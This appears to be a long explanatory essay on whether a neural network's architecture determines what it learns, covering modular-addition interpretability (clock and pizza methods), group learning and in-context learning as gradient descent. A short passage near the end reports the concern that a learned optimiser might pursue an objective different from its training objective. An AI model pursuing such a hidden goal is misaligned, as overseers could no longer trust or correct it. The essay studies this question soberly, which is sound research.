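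Kaarel argues that to think well about a mathematical object one has to think in terms of it, as students of linear algebra learn to do. This is a reply to the objection that a system could invent radically new mathematical objects but go on thinking about them in the same way as before. If Kaarel is right, the system's thinking would consist largely of things it had invented, even if its designers had meant only to let it add new entries to a list.

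This doesn't require a system that can rewrite every part of itself. People can't redesign their visual system, and most can't picture a four-dimensional cube. But they may still be able to answer Kaarel's question of what three-dimensional shape you get if you hang such a cube from a corner and slice it horizontally through the centre.

Each corner of the four-dimensional cube has four coordinates, all 0 or 1. Height depends only on their sum, which is 0 at the lowest corner and 4 at the highest, so the slice halfway up consists of the points where the sum is 2. An edge joins two corners whose sums differ by 1, so the slice meets the edges only at the six corners with exactly two 1s. Each of these has one opposite, in which the 0s and 1s are swapped, and is equally far from the other four. The slice is therefore an octahedron, the solid made of two square pyramids joined at their bases.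 A person who can't see in four dimensions can still work this out by using coordinates, which people have to learn.

AlphaZero, Byrnes's example of superhuman play, is harder for Kaarel to answer, because it searched through possible moves the same way in its last practice game as in its first. So a system can get very far in at least one demanding subject without reinventing its thinking on every level. Kaarel's claim is about mathematics, science, technology and philosophy, so he could say that Go, whose rules never change, is too narrow to count.

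AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, doesn't support the case for understanding a system through its fixed part. *Limits to legibility* divides it into a tree search, which people designed and whose reasoning anyone can follow as a sequence of board positions, and a learned network, which supplies something like a feeling about how promising a position is. The post concludes that AlphaGo could present part of its reasoning, but "not the most important part".

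Kaarel is unsure how far his claim extends. He thinks it may be true that no set of clear ideas would produce a system of this kind that could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, even with a galaxy's worth of computing, but he is reluctant to make such a sweeping claim. When Hallgren asked how certain he was, Kaarel put about 93% on his general view that thinking is endlessly rich. He called it "less clear" whether an understandable AI mathematician is possible, and said the answer might depend on what people want "understandable" to mean.

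### A specification is not yet an understanding

Kaarel's best illustration of the difference is a cube. Anyone can specify a cube and find by trial that 24 rotations leave it looking the same. It is less obvious that these rotations match the 24 possible orderings of the four long diagonals that join opposite corners. Each rotation puts the diagonals in a different order, and every order occurs. Someone who sees this can work out the effect of two rotations in a row by shuffling four labels.

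The example supports Kaarel, because a person can have a complete specification of the cube without knowing this. But it also shows that a good idea can close such a gap without any more information about the cube.

For a neural network, whether a good idea could close the gap depends on what the person starts with. No insight into the architecture alone will reveal what the weights contain, as the AND and OR neurons showed. Someone who has the whole training recipe still faces an enormous calculation, as the Go example illustrated. The weights contain the result of that calculation, but Kaarel also distinguishes having a network's weights from understanding the network, so his argument does not support the view that having the weights is enough to understand it.

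The case against the architecture-only view doesn't depend on mathematics being infinite, because it already holds for a single neuron with three adjustable numbers. Infinity supports a separate claim about systems that keep learning, which is that people who had studied everything such a system knows today would still not know how it will think later. Kaarel compares this to knowing the position and motion of every atom when evolution began, and asking what evolution would be doing billions of years later.

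### What a newborn already has

Byrnes's main example of a finite learning algorithm is the one he thinks the genome builds into the brain. Kaarel began his reply by conceding that making an artificial copy of a newborn's mind is almost certainly a finite problem. He thinks people might solve it by studying the structures relevant to learning, and that such copies might then grow up into fairly normal people. Someone who only wants to build a newborn's mind may therefore say that its learning algorithm is most of what they need to know.

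For other aims, Kaarel disagrees. A newborn's learning structures are probably already very complicated, and they are unlikely to be close to optimal because they come from evolution, which "pretty much cannot even invent wheels". People also acquire much of what they use to learn. Language is central to how they learn, for example, but a fetus has only the capacity to gain it. Kaarel accepts that some important brain structures hardly change as a person grows up, but he asks why these alone should count as "the" human learning algorithm when the methods people pick up later also help them learn.

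One possible answer is that people can reprogram themselves into almost anything, so the newborn's algorithm potentially contains every better method already. Kaarel replies that if people can replace their way of doing mathematics with a completely different one, the fixed algorithm isn't what does the mathematics. This reply is good but goes a little too far. A processor doesn't explain the spreadsheet that runs on it, but the spreadsheet can't run without one, and the processor limits its speed.

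Kaarel then returns to the comparison with a universe. Someone who asks how stars, living things and mathematicians come about could be told to start with certain physical laws and a random state, then wait. All these things would appear in that setting, but the answer would hardly explain any of them. He guesses that knowing a newborn's learning algorithm is much more like having this answer than Byrnes thinks.

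The comparison is probably too pessimistic for at least some learning rules. Saxe and colleagues predicted from the fixed part that their simplified networks would learn strong regularities before weak ones. That makes the learning rule more like natural selection than the laws of physics. But the learning rule still leaves unexplained most of what people would want to know about a network that proves theorems.

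Byrnes and Kaarel agree on more facts than their exchange suggests. Byrnes accepts that there may be endless things to learn and endless strategies for learning them, and that no simple theory predicts how quickly a learner will find any one of them. Kaarel accepts that a finite system could start a process that goes extraordinarily far. They do seem to disagree about how much of an adult's ability to learn comes from structures present at birth and how much from language, notation and other acquired methods, but neither offers measurements.

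The rest of their disagreement is about what an understanding should let people do. Byrnes wants to know that a machine would be able to work things out in all areas, and why. A general explanation of the algorithm may be enough for that. Kaarel wants to know how people come to understand something new in mathematics or philosophy, and what a thinking system will eventually become. The same explanation could leave these questions mostly unanswered, in which case Byrnes and Kaarel would both be right.

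### Language models that have stopped learning

Most of Kaarel's argument concerns minds that keep improving, and an ordinary language model doesn't fit this description because its weights stop changing when training ends. It can still learn a new task from examples in its input, which researchers call *in-context learning*, and it can introduce a useful notation early in a chain of thought and rely on it later. But it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it starts the next conversation without the notation unless someone saves it. A single model of this kind is finite, so the claim that understanding will always lag behind applies better to a long succession of models, or to a system that keeps updating its weights or its stored notes.

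In a footnote to his reply, Kaarel also concedes that much of what people learn may be close to copying ways of thinking that other people already have, and that something in this area is finite. This matters more for language models than for the newborns he was discussing, because a model that learns to predict human writing does a great deal of such copying. The argument from endless novelty is therefore weaker for the first phase of training than for the further training of reasoning models, where rewards for correct answers could favour methods that nobody has written down.

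Even when a model only copies, you can't tell from its architecture what it has copied. A commenter on Wyeth's post notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simple, readable learning algorithm, yet Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has always considered the model inscrutable.

Shane Legg proved that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself, where the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Wyeth applies this theorem to transformers. The training code that people write is fairly simple, but the learner that they use, and whose abilities impress them, is the trained model, which learns in context and is extremely complicated.

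The theorem counts against the hope that a short program could predict everything well without taking in anything complicated. It doesn't count against the training-recipe view, because the recipe includes the data, which gives the trained model most of its complexity. The theorem also doesn't show that a long program must be hard to understand, and Ierusalem and Senin's 10,000 lines of ordinary code illustrate that it need not be.

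Wyeth goes further and suspects that a short algorithm for intelligence would learn and modify itself until it "looks like noise", since a perfectly compressed object has no patterns left to compress. He calls this speculation. Trained networks haven't reached that point. Researchers can compress many of them a good deal, and whatever makes them compressible is structure that someone might find.

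## Whether one architecture always learns the same method

If architecture determined how a network reasons, networks with the same architecture trained on the same task should all learn the same method. Testing this requires a task that can be solved in more than one way and networks small enough to analyze in detail. Most researchers have used *modular addition*, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 7 + 8 is 3, because eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

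The experiments usually replace 12 with a larger number such as 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums. The network starts with no information about the numbers' order or size. Each number is a token with its own list of weights, called its *embedding*, and training has to arrange these lists usefully. Researchers train the network on some of the sums and test it on the rest, so it can't get every test sum right by memorising the training sums.

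Many of these networks memorise anyway at first. They get every training sum right but nearly every other sum wrong. Much later, often abruptly, they start getting the others right too. Researchers call this delay *grokking*. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied it in 2023 in a small transformer. The network was trained on only 30% of the sums and eventually got all of them right, according to *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026). They divided its training into three phases, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists as memorisation, the formation of a circuit that does the addition, and cleanup.

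### The clock

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by adding angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the *clock*. For example, to add 7 and 8 on a 12-hour dial, where the hours are 30° apart, we add 210° and 240°. The sum is 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is 3 o'clock.

The network works with the coordinates of each point, which are the cosine and sine of its angle. Two formulas from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

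cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

The coordinates of 7 are (−0.87, −0.5) and those of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87). The formulas combine them into (0, 1), the point at 90°. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The right answer, 3, scores 1. Its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.87, and 9, which is opposite 3 on the dial, scores −1.

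Both formulas multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this directly because it mixes tokens in proportions that depend on the tokens themselves, whereas most of a transformer only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results.

The researchers found the circles with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Neighbouring numbers are one step apart on the circle at frequency 1 and five steps apart at frequency 5. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in the weights, activity and attention of such networks. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their interpretation with ablations, which remove part of a network to see what stops working.

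### The pizza

Zhong and colleagues then trained a transformer whose attention gives every token the same weight. This network can't use attention to multiply, but it still learned to add perfectly, and its embeddings still formed circles. They call its method the *pizza*.

The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. For 7 and 8, this midpoint lies in the direction 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, 45°. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre of the dial, and that line stands for the answer 3. Each of the other eleven answers has its own line, and the network has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

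Doubling the direction gives the answer, since twice 45° is 90° and twice 225° is 450°, which is again 90°. A network can double a direction using absolute values, which ignore the sign of a number. These are easy to build from the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, one version that Zhong and colleagues give computes a new point with the coordinates

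|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

The midpoint of 1 and 2 is (0.68, 0.68), and the midpoint of 7 and 8 is (−0.68, −0.68). The formulas turn both into (0, 0.97), which points to 3 o'clock. The formulas are exact here but only approximate for some other directions.

The new point is as far from the centre as the midpoint was, and this distance varies a lot.

| Pair | Right answer | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
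|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 45° | 0.97 |
| 7 and 8 | 3 | 225° | 0.97 |
| 6 and 9 | 3 | 225° | 0.71 |
| 5 and 10 | 3 | 225° | 0.26 |
| 0 and 6 | 6 | none | 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |

The method fails when the two hours are opposite each other on the dial. The midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, but the first pair should give 6 and the second 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close enough to cause the same problem.

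A network can avoid this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. The main circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network have frequencies 3, 17 and 44. At frequency 3, the numbers 0 and 29 are 171° apart and their midpoint is only 0.08 from the centre. On that circle alone, the right answer would outscore the best wrong one by less than 0.001. But the midpoint is 0.44 from the centre at frequency 17 and 0.39 at frequency 44, and if the network adds the scores from all three circles, the right answer leads by about 0.20.

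When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in this network's embeddings, the network got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. Pizza networks also tend to pair a circle with a second one at twice the frequency, which puts numbers that were nearly opposite each other on the first circle side by side.

### Telling the two apart

Both methods give perfect answers, so Zhong and colleagues couldn't use accuracy to tell them apart. In one test, they shifted the embedding of each number slightly in turn and compared the effects on an answer's score. The pizza method uses only the midpoint of the two embeddings, so the same shift in either has the same effect. The clock method multiplies the coordinates of one embedding by those of the other, so the effect of shifting 7 depends on where 8 is, and the two effects generally differ. The network with fixed attention scored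 99.4% for symmetry, and one with ordinary attention scored 33.4%.

The other test is whether the right answer's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It does in the pizza method, as the last column of the table shows, but not in the clock method. On a scale where 0 means that distance explains everything and 1 means it explains nothing, the network with fixed attention got 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention got 0.85.

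Zhong and colleagues also wrote formulas for the scores that each method predicts and compared them with the scores from single circles of the fixed-attention network. The pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. In another pizza network, which has no attention, they traced the arithmetic through the weights. One circle uses 44 hidden units, far more than the few absolute values in the formulas above, but together the units produce nearly the same curve. This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between diagrams because it connects the method to the network's actual calculations.

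### How far the architecture decides

Ordinary and fixed attention are different architectures, so the comparison so far might only show that each design has its own method. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained many one-layer transformers that blended the two in varying proportions, set by an *attention rate* from 0 (fully fixed) to 1 (ordinary). As the rate rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza method to the clock method. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher attention rate.

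Zhong and colleagues propose that widening a network makes its ordinary layers much more capable but improves attention less, because each attention fraction is still a single number. The ordinary layers then do more of the computation, which makes the network more likely to learn the pizza method. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't test it separately.

Other design features also matter. Networks without attention behaved very differently depending on whether they added the two embeddings or joined them end to end. McCracken and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learns every available frequency (29 for the number 59). With trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer, the network learns only a handful, and they write that they don't know why.

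So the architecture affects which method a network learns, but mostly by changing how likely each method is. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, and after several tries they got one that met their definition of a pizza. Some networks may use the clock method on some of their circles and the pizza method on others.

Many of the networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Only 34.3% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their threshold for a circle was strict, so some of the rejected networks may have used slightly untidy circles. They give no separate totals for clocks and pizzas, but such totals would mean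 little because they would depend on how many networks they trained at each attention rate.

### Whether clock and pizza are one method

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one strategy, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem breaks a modular sum into smaller ones. On the 12-hour dial, the answer's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify it. For 7 + 8, the remainders after division by 3 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, or 0 once they wrap around. The remainders after division by 4 are 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The only hour that leaves 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4 is 3 o'clock.

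Circles can do the same job. At frequency 4, the hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 are all at the same point, so this circle shows only the remainder after division by 3. For 7 + 8, it narrows the answer to 0, 3, 6 or 9. The circle at frequency 3 narrows it to 3, 7 or 11, and only 3 fits both.

This doesn't work exactly for 59, which is prime, because no two numbers land on the same point. Each circle still gives high scores to the answers near the right one, but which answers are near it depends on the frequency. In a clock with frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the right answer would score 3 in total and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 1.94. With only one of these circles, they would score 1 and 0.994.

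McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows very slowly with the range of numbers it handles. By their formula, with 59 numbers, four randomly picked frequencies are enough for an even chance that the right answer scores more than 0.4 above every other. With 5,900 numbers, eight are enough for an even chance of a lead of more than 0.8.

The researchers tested the idea on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In most settings, they could replace the neurons' activity with fitted waves without lowering the network's accuracy. They had expected networks to use the exact theorem when the fixed number can be factored, as 66 can. The networks were more likely to learn frequencies that fit the theorem, but often learned only one of these, alongside others that didn't fit. The researchers then found no meaningful difference between neurons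 with frequencies that fit and neurons with frequencies that didn't, which led them to the approximate version.

McCracken and colleagues describe the clock and the pizza as very different circuits that can carry out the same strategy, which they compare to a standard search procedure that programmers can write in several ways.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that networks with ordinary and with fixed attention learn the same method, and that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They trained hundreds of networks of each kind and re-examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. A clock should place each pair of numbers on the rim of a circle, at the angle of their sum. In the published network, the pairs instead filled a disc, as midpoints between points on a circle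 do.

That is a serious problem for the original account, but the new claim is also too strong. It rests partly on a theorem about neurons whose input is a wave in the first number plus a wave in the second. A clock needs waves in the sum of the two numbers, so the theorem rules out clocks by assumption. The real evidence for the claim is that neurons in the first layer after attention mostly fit the assumed form.

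Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report exceptions. In networks with ordinary attention, a few of these neurons do carry a wave in the sum, which is what a clock would produce. The two kinds of network are close on the distance between the two numbers at which neurons respond most strongly, but the paper's appendix describes the difference between them on Zhong and colleagues' symmetry test as "very strong". Architecture therefore still makes a measurable difference, but rather than using only one method, networks with ordinary attention probably do most of their addition the pizza way and a little of it the clock way.

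Networks that join the two embeddings end to end learn something different. They keep the two numbers separate, in four coordinates instead of two, so opposite numbers don't end up at the centre. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same solution as the pizza, because adding the coordinates in pairs produces the pizza's disc. But that addition discards the very information whose loss makes the pizza fail. The two methods therefore fail on different sums, and are the same only in a fairly loose sense.

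### Shuffling cards

Modular addition is a simple example of a *group*, a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form a more complicated group. A network can learn to predict which single shuffle has the same effect as two shuffles in a row.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks learn one method for all groups. The method represents each operation as a matrix, a table of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. For modular addition the matrices can be rotations, which gives the clock. They report that networks consistently learned this method, but they call the evidence for universality "mixed" because a group can have several suitable sets of matrices, and it was arbitrary which of these a network learned and in what order.

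Later work disputed even the common method. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues trained networks on shuffles under identical conditions and found circuits that use *cosets*. For card shuffles, a coset can be a set such as "all shuffles that move the top card to third place". Suppose the first shuffle moves the top card to second place and the second shuffle moves the second card to third place. The combined shuffle then moves the top card to third place. Only 24 of the 120 shuffles do that, and a few more facts of this kind narrow the 24 down to one.

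This resembles the way circles narrow down a modular sum. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested the groups between modular addition and shuffles. Researchers in this dispute have also described different methods for the same kind of network, so some of the variety may be in their descriptions rather than in the networks.

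### How closely two methods have to match

Whether these networks all learn the same method depends on how much detail counts as part of the method. Many of them place numbers on circles and combine evidence from several frequencies, an approach that seems fairly general. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic patterns and the same trigonometry in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours.

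At a finer level, the networks differ in how they combine the two numbers, which the architecture influences. At a still finer level, they differ in which neurons handle which frequencies, and the architecture has very little influence on this. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the frequencies compete inside each neuron during training. The frequency that starts out strong and well aligned wins, so the outcome depends on the random starting values. In the paper's main example, 512 neurons cover all 11 frequencies available for the number 23, and the starting values determine only which neuron handles which frequency. A network that learns only a few frequencies can learn different ones each time it is trained, which is a simple case of the result depending on the path training takes.

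The number of neurons that take part in the addition can also vary, even when the architecture, data and starting values stay the same. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and changed only the learning rule. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based method, and none produced the pizza method. But the networks used the equivalent of about 154 neurons in the first hidden layer for the addition with ordinary training, and about 254 when the learning signal was equally large for every neuron.

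This affects what the networks can do later. Those that spread the work over more neurons were less impaired when the researchers deleted some at random. Those that used fewer neurons learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using their idle neurons. Knowing only that all the networks add with waves would not reveal either difference.

Knowing a network's broad strategy is often enough to predict that it will get unseen sums right, but predicting the effects of damage takes more detail. If we know that a network uses the pizza method, we can predict that removing a circle will hurt some sums much more than others. To predict which ones, we also need the network's frequencies, which we can find only by looking at the weights or repeating the training run.

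## Whether learned content works as a program of its own

The addition networks learned procedures that nobody wrote. Someone who emphasizes the fixed architecture could reply that the learned weights are still only data, because the architecture always does the same multiplications and additions, whatever numbers the weights supply. On this view, anyone who has read the code knows the procedure and lacks only the details.

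### Processor and software

Calling something data doesn't settle whether it also works as a program. Nearly every modern computer is a stored-program computer, which keeps its programs as lists of numbers in the same memory as its data. The processor reads a number, carries out the instruction it stands for, and moves on. Someone who knew every detail of the circuits couldn't tell from them whether the computer was running a chess program or a tax program. Both programs are data to the processor, but anyone who wants to know why the computer moved its bishop has to look at the chess program.

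Networks are similar in that the same architecture runs with any weights, as with the AND and OR neurons. But weights aren't a list of instructions. A processor can repeat steps, so a short program may run for a second or a year, whereas a forward pass on a given text takes the same number of steps whatever the weights are. A processor with enough memory can also run any program, while no weights make a single neuron compute XOR.

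The philosopher Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, stresses another difference. A computer keeps its memory separate from the machinery that computes with it, but a network stores what it has learned by changing how it computes. Shea discusses an argument by Gallistel and King that this is very wasteful, because a system without a separate memory needs a response ready for every possible history. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible histories, and thirty have more than a billion. A computer can instead store the events and look them up when they matter.

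Shea doesn't think this argument is decisive, since networks have achieved more without a separate memory than the argument would lead us to expect. Language models also only partly lack a separate memory. Their weights combine memory and computation, but the text in their input works much like a separate memory, because the model can add to it and use attention to look things up in it.

### Specific links and general procedures

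A table of facts and a program are both stored as numbers in a memory, so we need more than that to tell whether a network has learned a procedure. Shea calls a step in a computation *content-specific* if it gives good results only because of the particular things it is about. A person may go straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks". This usually works because dogs bark, but it fails if we replace dogs with parrots. A *non-content-specific* step works the same way whatever it is about. "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies" is still good reasoning if we replace sparrows with robins.

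At the lowest level, everything a network does is general, since multiplication works the same way for all numbers. Shea argued in 2021 that basic deep networks mostly take content-specific steps at a higher level, where patterns of activity stand for things such as edges, shapes or dogs. An image classifier seems to turn one arrangement of edges into one shape and another arrangement into another, and how it recognises trains has no bearing on how it should recognise cherries. He accepts that networks can also learn general procedures, and cites evidence that some parts of language models do fairly general jobs, such as attending to whichever word is the object of a sentence.

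The addition networks learn a separate place on a circle for each number, but the steps that follow treat all pairs of numbers in much the same way.

If a network learned only associations, like the one from dogs to barking, its weights could almost be called data, which the network would use in a uniform way. But if the weights also contain general procedures, those procedures operate on data of their own. In-context learning is a good place to look for such procedures because the data arrive after training has ended.

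### Learning a rule from examples

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a transformer on numbers instead of text in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Each prompt contained examples of a hidden rule that turns a list of numbers into a single number. With lists of two numbers, the rule might be three times the first minus twice the second. The examples (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → −2 are enough to work out this rule, which gives 4 for (2, 1). The researchers used lists of 20 numbers and drew a new rule at random for every prompt.

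Their model had 9.5 million weights and was trained on 32 million prompts. On rules it had never seen, it did almost as well as *least squares*, a standard method that chooses the rule with the smallest total squared error on the examples. No method can do better on this task. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, least squares has an error of 0 with 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

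The network must have learned a way of finding rules, because it can't have done this by memorising them. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among all 32 million training rules would give an error of about 0.2. They also trained a version on only 10,000 different rules, where the best match would give an error of about 0.5, and it did about as well as the original.

This counts against part of Shea's account, which attributes GPT-3's ability to learn from examples to machinery dedicated to a very large number of possible inputs. Whatever GPT-3 does, the regression network has a procedure that works on rules that weren't in its training data, without any change to its weights. Garg and colleagues also trained transformers that could work out a decision tree, a kind of flowchart, from 100 examples, and these outperformed two standard methods for learning decision trees.

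Language models may rely more on what they learned in training. Given "maison → house" and "chat → cat", a model may answer "dog" for "chien" because it has already learned French and the examples only show that the task is translation. Garg and colleagues point out that it is unclear how often large models learn a new task from examples and how often they use one they learned in training. They chose random rules to remove this ambiguity.

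### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

These experiments show that a transformer can learn from examples, but not how it does so. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a single layer of *linear attention* can carry out one step of gradient descent, the same kind of procedure that trains the network. Linear attention leaves out the conversion of attention scores into fractions that sum to one.

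Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x, and the prompt contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query x = 3. A learner that uses gradient descent could start with the guess y = w·x, where w = 0. If the loss is half the average squared error, the gradient for w is the average of x·(w·x − y), which is −(1·2 + 2·4)/2 = −5. One step of size 0.2 moves w from 0 to 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3.

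The attention layer gets the same result without computing w. It uses the new x as the query, the examples' x as keys and their y as values.

1. It multiplies the query by each key, which gives 3·1 = 3 and 3·2 = 6.
2. It multiplies these scores by the values, which gives 3·2 = 6 and 6·4 = 24.
3. It adds the results to get 30 and multiplies by 0.1, which is the step size divided by the number of examples. The prediction is 3.

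The two results always agree, because both methods compute

(step size / number of examples) × sum of (y × x × new x)

Gradient descent adds up the examples first and multiplies by the new x at the end, whereas attention multiplies by the new x first.

The layer also subtracts from each example's answer the part that the current guess already explains, and the next layer works on what remains.

| Layers so far | What remains of the two answers | Prediction for x = 3 |
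|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

In this example, every layer halves the distance to the right answer, 6. The weights only specify which numbers the layer uses as keys, queries and values, and that it multiplies by 0.1. They don't contain the rule y = 2x, which appears only in the prompt. If a trained network has weights like these, it has learned a procedure.

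### Whether trained networks do this

To find out, von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers of linear attention on prompts with random rules. The trained weights closely matched the ones they had constructed, once they corrected for a difference in scale that doesn't affect the output. A layer with the average of the two sets worked just as well as either. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved that in a simplified linear transformer, the best possible weights for this task carry out one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent, which adjusts the gradient in a fixed way before taking the step.

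Good predictions alone would have been much weaker evidence, because different methods can make the same ones. *Ridge regression*, a version of least squares that prefers small weights, computes

w = sum of (x × y) / (sum of x² + λ)

where λ sets how strong the preference is. If λ = 5, the two examples above give w = 10/10 = 1, exactly as one step of gradient descent did. The methods differ when the inputs are larger. For the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, the gradient step overshoots to w = 4 and predicts 12 for x = 3. Ridge regression gives w = 1.6 and predicts 4.8.

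Von Oswald and colleagues ran such a test with inputs larger than those used in training. Gradient descent with the original step size quickly got worse, and so did the trained layer, in the same way. This is good evidence that the layer uses gradient descent, because another accurate method would probably have made different mistakes.

The evidence is weaker for networks closer to those used in practice. A network that applies one layer twice beats two steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues matched it with a variant that also shrinks the inputs in the directions where they vary most. For a network with five different layers, they had to tune ten extra numbers to get a match, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now made the predictions worse. The match was also worse with standard attention. The deeper networks therefore probably do something like gradient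 descent, but it isn't clear that they follow the researchers' exact procedure.

In most of these experiments, a single token contained both an example's input and its answer, unlike in ordinary text. When the researchers put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network seemed to use the first layer to copy each answer next to its input and the second to take one gradient step. This suggests that networks can learn to arrange the data themselves, though training took about ten times as long.

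Networks can also use this method when the rule isn't a straight line. Earlier layers turn the input into useful features, and attention then learns a simple rule about those features. Von Oswald and colleagues found that transformers trained on sine waves behaved very much like this, and *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) reports a similar pattern in other trained transformers. Such a network combines Shea's two kinds of computation, because its features are suited to a particular subject but its learning step isn't specific to that subject.

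Other experiments suggest that accurate transformers, like the addition networks, may learn different methods for the same task. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes 2024 research that used examples designed to mislead a model. If a transformer used a textbook algorithm, examples that fooled one should usually fool the other. Often they didn't, and examples that fooled one transformer often failed to fool another that differed only in its random starting values.

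How language models trained on ordinary text learn from examples in their input, known as in-context learning, is still disputed. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that such models in effect train themselves on the examples, and found that in-context learning resembled real further training in several respects. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the supporting experiments used networks trained specifically to learn from examples, and that the hand-constructed weights were unlike those of real models. They also found that putting examples in the input of LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta, changed its outputs differently than gradient descent on the same examples did. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open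 hypothesis".

This dispute is about which procedure the models use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a network using ridge regression instead would still be working out a new rule from the data in its input. So the small regression networks have clearly learned a procedure. For large language models, a serious alternative explanation is that they pick a task they already know.

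### Learned procedures that optimise

*Mesa-optimisation* occurs when training produces a network that itself searches for good solutions or learns. Von Oswald and colleagues take the term from a 2019 AI safety paper by Evan Hubinger and others, who worried mainly that a learned optimiser might pursue a different objective from the one used to train it.

A single attention layer that takes one gradient step only just qualifies, because we could equally say that it combines the examples' answers, giving more weight to examples similar to the new input. Networks that reduce their error layer by layer are better cases. Shea describes another kind of network, trained with rewards on many related tasks. With its weights fixed, such a network can keep track of which pictures currently earn a reward and adjust when the reward probabilities change.

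In all these cases, the training tasks required the network to learn from recent inputs, so it isn't surprising that it did. The learned procedures also appear to work towards the goal the researchers set. These experiments therefore show that mesa-optimisation happens, but give no evidence that a language model has a separate goal of its own.

Whether a network's weights stay fixed while it learns from examples in its prompt depends partly on how we describe the process. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that the examples affect a transformer block's output in the same way as a simple change to the block's weights would without them. Suppose a weight of 2 multiplies an input of 3, and attention to the examples raises the input to 4. The output is then 8, which a weight of 8/3 would give with the original input of 3.

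Any effect the examples have can be described as a change in weight, so this description doesn't show that the network has learned anything. The equivalent weight can also differ from one input to another. If the examples raised an input of 6 to 7, the equivalent weight would be 7/3. The stored weight stays at 2, and the next prompt starts from 2 again.

### One set of weights for every program

In the regression experiments, the prompt supplies data to a procedure stored in the weights. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Ask, and it shall be given* that the prompt can supply the procedure too. They construct a single transformer with fixed weights that can compute any function a computer can, as long as the prompt contains a suitable program.

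The programs work on two tapes of 0s and 1s. An instruction can move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on what the current cell contains, or stop. Leaving aside how the paper encodes inputs, this program flips a single digit:

1. If the cell contains 1, go to instruction 4.
2. Write 1.
3. Stop.
4. Write 0.
5. Stop.

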